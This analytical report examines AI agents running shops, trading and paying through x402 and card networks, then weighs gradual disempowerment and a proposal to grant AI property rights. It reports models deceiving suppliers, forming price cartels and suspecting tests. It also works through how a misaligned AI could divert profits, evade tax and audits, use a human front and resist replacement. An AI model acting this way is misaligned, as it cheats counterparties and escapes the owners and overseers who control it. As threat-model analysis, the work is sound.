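In spring 2025 Anthropic let a copy of its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payments. Claudius looked for products online, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs did the physical work and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

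The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists the mistakes. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it made up. The biggest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others made similar requests, and Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

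Anthropic's second-phase *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a much better business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic says these mandatory checks were among the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

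Claudius also got an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which was less useful. In one message, Seymour reported revenue of $408.75 for the day and $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, and miscalculated the remaining amount by $63.55. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled the number of refunds. Seymour approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

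Both agents were still easy to fool. They were ready to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI running a machine in their newsroom to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a report on a third phase, but its vending machine was still running in 2026. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* mentions others at OpenAI and xAI. Andon Labs now considers vending machines "too easy" for the models (quoted in Blockworks).

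In the first phase, poor judgment was enough to stop Claudius from making money. By the end of 2025 it could make a profit but could not spend it on its own goals. Anthropic let it collect payments but deliberately gave it no way to pay anyone, so a human had to approve every purchase.

### Andon Market

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, has more freedom to spend. The company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. The shop opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games and snacks.

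Luna told Sherwood News that it owned the shop, and Andon Market's website calls Luna the "Owner". Neither statement makes Luna the legal owner. The lease and the credit card depend on the signatures of the founders, who could cancel the card or close the shop at any time. Luna is not the legal employer of the shop's two staff either. Their employer is Andon Labs or, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, Andon Market.

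Two weeks after the store opened, Luna expected a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name at about the same time, reports that revenue was growing but acknowledges that novelty brings people in only once.

By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and sales did not cover even the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. To buy a soda, the reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard the brand name as "lollipops". If the shop keeps losing about $8,000 a month, the money will run out around April 2027, two years before the lease ends.

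Luna's record as a manager is mixed. A clerk called it decent and flexible about time off, but also said that it was "almost like I'm running the store". In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that humans at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

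Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has similar problems. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with about $21,000. In roughly its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Part of that went to setting up the business, but some went to 3,000 rubber gloves and to canned tomatoes that none of its dishes used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) cites an Andon Labs employee who blames such purchases on Mona's limited memory, since it forgets what it has already ordered. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

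It is hard to know how much of the loss is the AI's fault without a human-run shop for comparison. Many human owners also lose money on a gift shop or café in its first year. But when an AI forgets its own orders and policies, that is a failure of skill, which a better model or better record-keeping could fix.

### Vending-Bench

The best evidence that AI models are getting better at business comes from a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The score is the model's bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs.

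| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The scores for Gemini and Fable are from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from mid-November. In September, Andon Labs found that the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. The research group Epoch AI quotes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000. At that rate, the best model would need almost five more years to reach this figure, though AI progress has often been faster than linear.

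A model's general ability predicts its score poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest public models but ranked only twelfth. It suspected it was being tested and mistook customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed small orders and bargained weakly, so it paid about 40 percent more than necessary for its goods.

The models cost little to run compared with what they earn in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees of $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year. The real shop and café could not cover their AI bills because hardly anyone came in. The simulated vending machine has customers from the start, so the benchmark mostly measures buying and pricing. High scores may not predict success in a business that must first attract customers.

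The models also make some of their money dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. In a version where several models compete, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and a cheated supplier could sue, so an AI that behaved like this in a real business could lose its earnings in court.

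### Alpha Arena

Trading needs no shelves or staff, and a good strategy works almost as well with $1 million as with $10,000. In October 2025 Nof1, an AI research company, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for a little over two weeks in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on a coin's price with borrowed money.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with about $12,200, a gain of 22 percent, and DeepSeek V3.1 finished with about $10,500. The other four lost between 31 and 63 percent, and GPT-5 came last with about $3,700. The six models' combined money fell from $60,000 to roughly $43,000. In a second contest later that year, this time trading US stocks, only one of eight models, a version of Grok 4.20, made money overall, with an average gain of about 12 percent.

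All these models are now obsolete, and the winners may have been lucky. If six traders had no skill, and each had an expected gain of zero with a standard deviation of 30 percent over two weeks, the chance that at least one would gain 22 percent or more would be about 80 percent. It would take many more contests to show that a model could trade profitably.

Better models may help less in trading than in shopkeeping. A shop can profit while its customers also benefit, but a short-term bet on a cryptocurrency's price makes money mostly at the expense of other traders, who can use the same models. An AI would need an edge over them, such as exclusive access to a stronger model.

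Lack of legal standing was less of an obstacle in this contest than in the shops. The first contest ran on Hyperliquid, an exchange that works through cryptocurrency wallets and did not require traders to show a passport. An AI with its own wallet key could have kept its winnings there in self-custody. The models kept nothing because the organiser, Nof1, funded and controlled the accounts, which was its choice and not a legal requirement.

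### How long it takes to grow from a small start

Even a skilled AI would need time to turn a small business into a large fortune. Suppose a human owner puts $100,000 into a company, the sum Luna received, and lets an AI agent run it. The company earns 40 percent a year on its capital after paying for the AI, and pays a quarter of its profit in federal and state tax. In the first year it makes $40,000, pays $10,000 in tax and has $30,000 left. If the owner reinvests all the after-tax profit each year, the company's capital grows by 30 percent a year and reaches $100,000 × 1.3ⁿ after *n* years.

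This is very optimistic. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that made Warren Buffett one of the richest people in the world, grew by about 20 percent a year over six decades.

| What happens to the profit | Growth per year | Years to $1 million | Years to $1 billion | Years to $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company evades tax and reinvests everything | 40% | 7 | 27 | 36 |
| It pays tax and reinvests the rest | 30% | 9 | 35 | 47 |
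| It pays tax, and a human front takes a tenth of the rest | 27% | 10 | 39 | 51 |
| It pays tax, and the owner takes a third of the rest | 20% | 13 | 51 | 67 |

The last column shows the lowest cost estimate for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. A company that paid taxes but distributed nothing to its owner would need almost 50 years to afford one.

Much faster growth is possible for a while. Gemini 4 Carbon multiplied its $500 by 33 in a simulated year, and at that rate it would have a billion dollars soon after its fourth year. But a single vending machine has limited space and customers. To keep growing that fast, the AI would need to add machines, expand to other cities and eventually enter other kinds of business, and competitors would copy whatever worked.

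Tax matters from the first year, while audits usually come later. Evading tax would bring the first billion about eight years closer, but it would also make honest earnings liable to seizure. A human officer has to sign an American company's tax return and would be personally at risk if the company evaded tax. Private American companies often need an audit only when a bank or an investor asks for one. A British company generally needs one after passing two of three limits, including sales of £15 million and assets of £7.5 million. The example company would pass the asset limit after about 18 years. An auditor would check its bank balances and might ask about large payments to unfamiliar suppliers, and those questions would be the most likely to expose an AI that was diverting money.

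The owner is a bigger obstacle than tax or audits, because the owner can take the profits, sell the business or replace the AI at any time, even without suspecting anything. Anthropic's shop went through three Claude models within a year because newer ones were better. A misaligned model would be very unlikely to still be running a company after 35 years, so any plan to save for that long would require its successors to share its goals. An owner who acted as a front and followed the AI's orders would remove this problem. Paying the front a tenth of the after-tax profit would delay the first billion by only about three years.

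An AI could also start with more money. At 30 percent growth, every tenfold increase in the starting sum shortens the time needed to reach a given total by almost nine years. One model that managed a thousand such companies, either ordinary ones or AICs of the kind proposed in Delaware, would start with $100 million under its control and pass $1 billion in the ninth year. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, telephone and banking. Large companies also rarely grow from profits alone, because investors give them money in return for shares. But investors want to see the accounts, and each of the thousand companies would have an owner who could dismiss its manager, so the AI would have to divert money without alerting too many investors or owners.

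## Payment systems for AI agents and the gradual transfer of economic control

Payment companies have built systems that let AI agents openly spend their owners' money, so an agent that runs a business can influence where money goes without secretly diverting it. If owners come to rely on these systems, AI could direct a large share of the economy's spending without owning any of the money.

*Agentic payments from the ground up*, Visa's summary of research it funded, distinguishes two kinds of purchase. In one, an agent buys something like a flight for a person, and an ordinary payment card works well. In the other, software pays other software for data or computing, usually much less than a dollar at a time. A card's fixed fee would exceed the price of the purchase, so these payments mostly use stablecoins.

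### Paying two cents with a stablecoin

The most widely used system for small payments is x402, an open standard that came out of Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare. Its name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Suppose a market researcher lets an agent buy company records at 2 cents each. Following the sequence in Coinbase's *How x402 works*, one purchase goes like this:

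1. The agent asks the seller's server for a record.
2. The server replies that it requires payment, and gives the price, the address to pay and the currencies it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment of 2 cents in USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a company that handles x402 payments for sellers, to check that the payment is valid.
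5. The server prepares the record and asks the facilitator to settle, which moves the 2 cents on the blockchain.
6. The server sends the record.

No human approves the purchase. If the researcher uses Coinbase's wallet for agents, the only identity check at sign-up is a code sent to an email address. The researcher has usually passed a fuller check at the bank or exchange that supplied the money. An AI that controlled an email account could probably open such a wallet by itself, but somebody would still have to send it coins.

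The owner sets spending limits that the agent cannot raise, and Coinbase gives 5 cents per payment and $5 per session as examples. Depending on how the agent connects to the wallet, it can either pay only x402 sellers or, as Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes, also send money to other addresses and trade coins. Coinbase keeps the secret key in both versions, so the agent cannot take it and use the wallet without Coinbase.

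Several parties can stop the spending. The owner can lower the limits or empty the wallet. Coinbase checks transfers from the wallet against sanctions lists, and its facilitator declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. Circle can freeze the coins. But nobody can reverse a completed payment, so a refund depends on the seller.

Circle has its own wallet for agents, and its rules about responsibility are unusually explicit. The *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) require a human user who is at least 18 and treat the agent as that person's tool. The user is responsible for everything the agent does, even without instructions, and for any agents it creates. Circle does not guarantee that its spending limits will always work, and it cannot tell whether a request with valid credentials reflects what the user wanted.

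An AI that held its own key would not need either company's wallet. It could sign x402 payments itself and look for sellers whose facilitators do little screening. It would still depend on Circle, which can freeze USDC. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the tracing company TRM Labs, found that about 99.6 percent of x402 payments by value are in USDC, so Circle can freeze nearly all the money in this supposedly open payment system. A holder who wants to exchange USDC for dollars directly with Circle must also register an account there.

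### Buying shoes with a card

Card networks have added agents to a system that already identifies its customers. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives the example of a customer who wants black running shoes for at most $150.

1. The company that operates the agent registers with Visa, giving its legal name and a business identification number.
2. The customer adds a card. Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that the agent can use.
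3. The customer's bank may send a one-time code to confirm who they are. The customer then sets up a passkey, which lets them approve later requests with their own phone or computer.
4. The customer asks for the shoes and approves the request. The agent sends Visa an instruction with a maximum price and an expiry time.
5. The agent shows the customer several pairs, and the customer picks one and chooses a card.
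6. The agent retrieves the payment details from Visa, pays the shop and reports the purchase.

In Visa's system, both the operator and the cardholder have passed an identity check. The cardholder's bank did theirs when they opened the account. The cardholder can cancel the instruction before the purchase, the bank can block the card, and Visa can refuse to give the payment details to an operator that is not on its register. The cardholder can also dispute the charge afterwards, which is impossible with x402.

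The agent decides little in this example because the customer picks the shoes. But the instruction form also has an optional field for recurring purchases, such as weekly ones. A customer who uses it could approve a whole series of purchases at once.

In April 2025, Mastercard launched a similar programme, Agent Pay, which also requires operators to register their agents (Mastercard, 2025). A year later, the company announced that all its card issuers in Europe were ready for it at network level, according to Glenbrook's *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce*. This means the cards can work with agents, but it doesn't mean people are using them that way.

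### How much agents really spend

x402 transactions number in the hundreds of millions, a figure that advocates of agent payments often cite, but the amounts are tiny and much of the activity is artificial.

| What the figure covers | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All x402 payments on three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | Hodge |
| The same, without self-payments and other suspicious flows | May 2025 to September 2026 | $25.6 million | Hodge |
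| The part that looks like AI agents | May 2025 to September 2026 | $0.15–1.9 million | Hodge |
| All x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain | September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | Ling and colleagues |
| The part that may be independent business | September 2025 to June 2026 | $0.19–20.3 million | Ling and colleagues |
| x402 payments without identified test and fake traffic | May 2025 to April 2026 | $15.0 million | Visa |
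| Machine Payments Protocol, a newer rival | March to April 2026 | $25,000 | Visa |

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), Ling, Zhou and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments on Base. In 21 percent of them, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64 percent stayed within groups of linked wallets. Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. Faking payments costs the payer almost nothing because the facilitator covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues calculate that someone could generate the same number of payments for about $356,000 in fees.

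The estimated range for independent business is very wide because the blockchain does not show who controls a wallet. The lower figure includes only money that sellers in a public catalogue received from apparently unrelated payers. The upper figure includes everything that could not be proved circular. Some linked wallets may belong to a company that holds wallets for many real customers.

Hodge used two tests to try to separate agents from ordinary scripts. The stricter one required small, varying payments over several months, and either more than one seller or an entry in a public register of agents. An agent that buys the same data at the same price every day would fail, so this test probably misses some agents. Even the payments that passed the looser test totaled less than $2 million in well over a year. Hodge estimates that agents currently account for $5,000 to $11,000 a month, roughly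 what Andon Labs pays in rent for Luna's shop.

Monthly x402 volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. By mid-August the average payment was just under 4 cents.

These figures leave out most of the money that AI agents influence. Luna spends with a corporate credit card, and a company that lets an agent choose its suppliers can pay them by ordinary bank transfer. These payments look the same as they did before agents were involved, so outsiders can't count them.

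### Banks and shops that keep agents out

An agent can also log in to its owner's bank account as if it were the owner. Many banks forbid customers to share their passwords, and they try to detect automated logins because thieves use them too. Blocking outside agents protects customers from fraud, but it also protects the bank's own app from competitors.

The law is unsettled on whether a bank must give an outside agent access to a customer's account. In the United States, a 2024 rule gave consumers the right to have an outside firm collect their account data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reopened the rule in August 2025 and asked, among other things, who may act as a consumer's representative. Because the rule was about data, even a broad definition of "representative" would not give agents a right to move money.

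Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over its browser, whose agent shops from customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally sided with Amazon, reasoning that the customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's, though an appeals court soon paused the order. If that reasoning survives, a bank could also use it to block an agent from an account, even with the owner's consent.

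### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Suppose a malicious web page tricks an agent into buying $2,000 of gift cards. The owner authorised the agent but not this purchase. According to Visa's report, the owner, the platform that ran the agent, the developer of the model and the shop might be held responsible for the loss, and there may be no clear precedent. Disputes become harder to resolve when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, because there is no single order to cancel.

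American law on bank transfers generally protects customers against unauthorised payments, but the protection is weaker if the customer gave someone else the means to pay. It is doubtful whether this exception covers software, because it refers to a "person". Contract law is clearer, since under American electronic commerce statutes software can make a contract that binds the person it acts for, even if no human looked at it. Circle's terms go further and put nearly all the risk on the user.

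This uncertainty slows delegation, because a cautious company will not give an agent a large budget if it cannot tell who would pay for a mistake. Clearer rules would make agents safer to use and would probably also lead owners to give them more control over money.

### Identifying the agent

Visa's and Mastercard's registers link each agent to a company that the network can hold responsible. They are a limited form of the "Know Your Agent" controls that *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes.

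Registers on public blockchains are weaker. One Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, lets agents list an identity and build a reputation, and another would give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI had reached their final form, although developers already use some of the drafts. Registration is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims of ownership, and Hodge reports that most participants do not register. Unregistered agents can still make payments, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks like any other authorised transfer of the same kind on the blockchain.

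*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that even when registration works, current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority.

Identity checks could hinder an escaped AI with no owner, but they would do much less to stop a misaligned agent that a reputable company had registered and given a budget, because that agent would pass them all.

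### What regulators have told companies

Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, advising organisations to limit what each agent can access and to make specific people accountable for it. In March, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's dealings with consumers as they would be for an employee's.

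An older European rule constrains agents more than either document. For most online payments, the payer must prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, and must approve a specific amount and recipient. An agent that finds a cheaper shop while its owner is asleep may have to wait for the owner to wake up and approve the payment. The rule has exemptions, including one for some payments under €30, and companies that sell agents would benefit from wider ones.

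### The gradual integration argument

All these controls are designed to guard against an agent acting against its owner's wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, describes how people could lose control even if agents mostly did as they were told.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. People would earn a smaller share of income, so their preferences would have less effect on what the economy produces. Companies that grew rich through AI could also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse. This could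 all happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or AI systems secretly planning to seize power.

Competition drives owners to delegate. Suppose two wholesalers each sell $2 million of goods a year and make a profit of 3 percent, or $60,000, before the cost of checking their agents' purchases. Each agent places 10,000 orders a year. A five-minute check by an employee who costs $60 an hour adds $5 per order. The first wholesaler checks every order, spends $50,000 and has $10,000 left. The second checks one order in twenty, spends $2,500 and has $57,500 left.

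The first wholesaler's checks save money only if each one prevents more than $5 of losses on average. If the agent makes a mistake in 2 percent of orders and each mistake costs $400, an unchecked order loses $8 on average, so checking every order makes sense. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.5 percent, the average loss falls to $2, and checking costs more than it saves. Owners would therefore have good reason to stop checking just as agents become more capable. A human check never makes sense for a payment of 4 cents.

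After enough of these decisions, AI would choose the suppliers, prices and investments of a large part of the economy. It would own none of the wealth it managed, and the bank would see nothing wrong. The account holder passed the identity check, the suppliers are real businesses, and the payments fit the company's usual pattern because the agent has made them for years. No crime or sanctioned party is involved, so there are no grounds for a freeze or forfeiture. Each transaction is authorised, in the sense that the owner allowed the agent to make purchases of that kind.

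A gradual transfer of economic control gets around all four claims of the argument that an AI cannot get rich. The AI does not need title to property or an account in its own name, there is nothing to seize, and the sums could be far larger than any theft. The argument for gradual transfer is much less specific about how control over many separate budgets would turn into lasting control over humanity's future.

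### Can owners take back control?

Owners can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, and today this is easy. The market researcher can set the agent's spending limit to zero in a minute. Withdrawing authority is harder for a company that has dismissed its human buyers, because it would have to hire and train new ones while its competitors kept their agents. An owner who loses confidence in one agent will probably replace it with another, which would remove a particular misaligned model but leave AI in charge of the spending.

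Governments could remove the second wholesaler's advantage by requiring every competitor to keep humans in charge of certain decisions. This is the best answer to the competition argument within one country, but it is harder to apply between competing countries. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments that depend on AI for revenue and advice would be less willing to impose such a requirement.

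The law also gives owners and directors duties that they cannot pass to software. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a responsible director could not deploy an agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke it. It also argues that most organisations already have AI agents in use without official approval, and that directors are often unaware of them. Legal duties let a court punish someone after harm has occurred, but they do not ensure that this person understands or makes the decisions. They can even encourage delegation, because directors who refused to use a more profitable agent would have to justify the refusal to shareholders.

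A third objection is that delegation does not give AI systems a common purpose. The agents of two wholesalers work against each other, and a thousand agents with $1 million each do not act together like one agent with $1 billion. This is a strong objection to counting all AI-directed money as funds for a takeover. It would be weaker if most agents ran on the same few models and those models shared a hidden goal, the kind of common defect that worries Zucca. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues does not require a shared goal, since people could lose influence to a competitive process that no one directs, though that would not quite be a takeover.

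Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain why loyal and capable agents would not help their owners notice the problem. An agent could warn a director that no one at the company understood its contracts any more. They answer that owners face a coordination problem. Each owner might understand the warning and still delegate, because holding back alone would mean losing business. This is plausible for wholesalers with thin profits, but less convincing for rich individuals, pension funds and governments, which control a great deal of wealth and can afford some inefficiency.

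### Signs that control is shifting

Transaction counts would be a poor measure of how much economic control has passed to AI, since scripts can inflate them and they leave out most delegated spending. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. That would show how much AI contributes, but even if that share were large, people could still be making the important decisions.

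More direct evidence would come from inside companies:

- **Review:** the share of spending that a human examines before the money leaves, especially for large contracts
- **Refusal:** how often managers reject an agent's recommendation, and whether they do so less often even when its advice is no better
- **Recovery:** how long a company needs to run its purchasing without AI in a planned test
- **Benefit:** whether profits still reach human owners and workers, or go increasingly into spending that agents propose

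Any one of these measures can mislead. Managers may reject fewer recommendations because the agent has improved, in which case their trust is justified. A falling rejection rate combined with failed recovery tests would be much more worrying, because managers would be neither used to overruling the agent nor able to do so. If companies regularly switched their agents off for a week and lost little money, the first reply to the gradual integration argument would look much stronger.

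There is almost no public evidence on how many company buyers now approve whatever an agent proposes. The x402 figures show that agents with their own wallets control very little money in 2026, and in Visa's example the customer still chooses the shoes, but neither provides that evidence.

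## The proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights

Payment systems for agents let AI spend money that belongs to someone else. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want the law to let some AI systems own money. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that an AI without property has less to lose by attacking people. If they are right, the legal barriers that keep AI systems from owning property make conflict with people more likely.

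Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It concerns misaligned systems of "moderate" power, which might escape human control but could also lose a fight. They would not let these systems copy or improve themselves freely or keep their activities private, and they take no firm position on whether AI systems should be able to vote.

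### Why each side would strike first

Under current law an AI system is the property of the company that made it, which can retrain or delete it at will. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals has reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The company also owns all the AI's time and everything it earns, so the AI cannot pursue its own goals independently. The AI therefore has reason to resist being replaced, and to disable the police and governments that would take the company's side. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum essay, describes the same situation and predicts that such systems will try to escape to other computers or to persuade people to free them.

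Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and an AI system as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In their model, humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI can attack by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
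|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace.

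The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters, but that order is also an assumption. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, an AI that expected humans to leave it alone would do better to leave them alone too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other versions of the game are possible and say they chose the hardest one to escape.

Threatening the AI with fines or prosecution would not help, because it already expects the company to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. In one example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it less harshly, so the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting would bring it only 1,000. This arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.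 Any protection also leaves humans with less, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

### How trade would change the payoffs

Humans and an AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. The AI would need property rights to keep the computing time, and the right to sue so that nobody could get better terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

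In the model, each side gains 3 from a completed exchange, while a successful attack brings 5,000. An attack ends the game, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

Trading is now best if the other side trades, but attacking is still best if it attacks, so peace is not certain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both take part. The AI's choice depends on how likely it thinks humans are to trade. If that probability is *p* and trade would bring *C* in total, trading has the higher expected payoff when *p* is greater than 1,000 ÷ (*C* − 4,000).

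| Exchanges the AI expects | Total gain from trade | How likely humans must be to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

If trade were only slightly better for an AI than attack, even a slight doubt about human intentions would make it strike. If it expected several thousand exchanges, it could be quite suspicious and still prefer to trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still dominate AI systems without much danger. Because humans would be giving up that advantage, AI systems would find it easier to believe that their intentions were peaceful.

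As evidence that trade prevents violence, Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded, which have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war also suggest that trade reduces conflict. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners, and Salib and Goldstein list the First World War among wars that a fear of rising rivals may have caused. All this evidence also comes from humans, who cannot replace the trading partners they kill with copies of themselves, as AI systems might be able to do.

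### Would an AI value future trade?

An AI has a reason to protect its savings only if it wants something that money can buy later, so a model that cares only about finishing its current task has no such reason. Even an AI that acquires money may not care about keeping it. The AI model ROME, for example, mined cryptocurrency without any known plan to use it.

The AI must also value later gains almost as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But more exchanges are enough only if the discount is very small. Suppose each exchange has a fixed chance of being the last, perhaps because lawmakers repeal the AI's rights or somebody destroys the AI. If that chance is above 0.06 percent, the expected gain from trade stays below 5,000 however long the game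 could last. With one exchange a day, a 0.06 percent chance per exchange means a risk of about 20 percent a year that trade ends.

The 20 percent figure has no special significance, since more valuable exchanges would allow for more risk. But an AI would need to expect its rights and its own goals to last for a long time, and today's models have little reason to expect either. Anthropic's office shop, for example, used three different models in less than a year.

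### Could humans commit to honouring the rights?

Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would keep their promise because trade makes them richer too. Governments let foreign companies and resident non-citizens own property although they cannot vote, and rarely tax them so heavily that the property becomes worthless.

However, the article describes a case in which a country's interest in trade did not protect its merchants. Portugal's Inquisition, a largely independent body within the Catholic church, seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. The king and the nobility could do little to stop it. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there, and Portugal lost much of its commercial class. The model treats humanity as one player, but an AI would have to worry about any agency or company that could profit from taking its property,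 even if the country as a whole lost by it.

Salib and Goldstein say that granting AI systems rights too early would not be very dangerous, since people would unite to override those rights if some AI systems did something terrifying. This raises another difficulty, because AI systems can rely less on the rights if humans can easily withdraw them in an emergency. An AI that had kept every contract could lose everything because of what a different AI had done.

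It is also unclear who would build an AI system with these rights. A company that spent billions of dollars training an AI would not want to lose the right to the AI's earnings. Episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview with Salib, discusses whether companies could profit from making such systems.

### What if the AI outgrows trade?

Trade keeps the peace between humans and AI systems only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to eventually do every job more efficiently than people, but argue that humans could still have a *comparative advantage*, meaning that they give up less than an AI would by doing a particular job. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because that half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI might hire people to maintain its servers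 so that it could use its chips for more valuable work.

The proposal works only if AI systems are short of something that human workers don't use up. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein write that if energy were scarce, AI systems would do better to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

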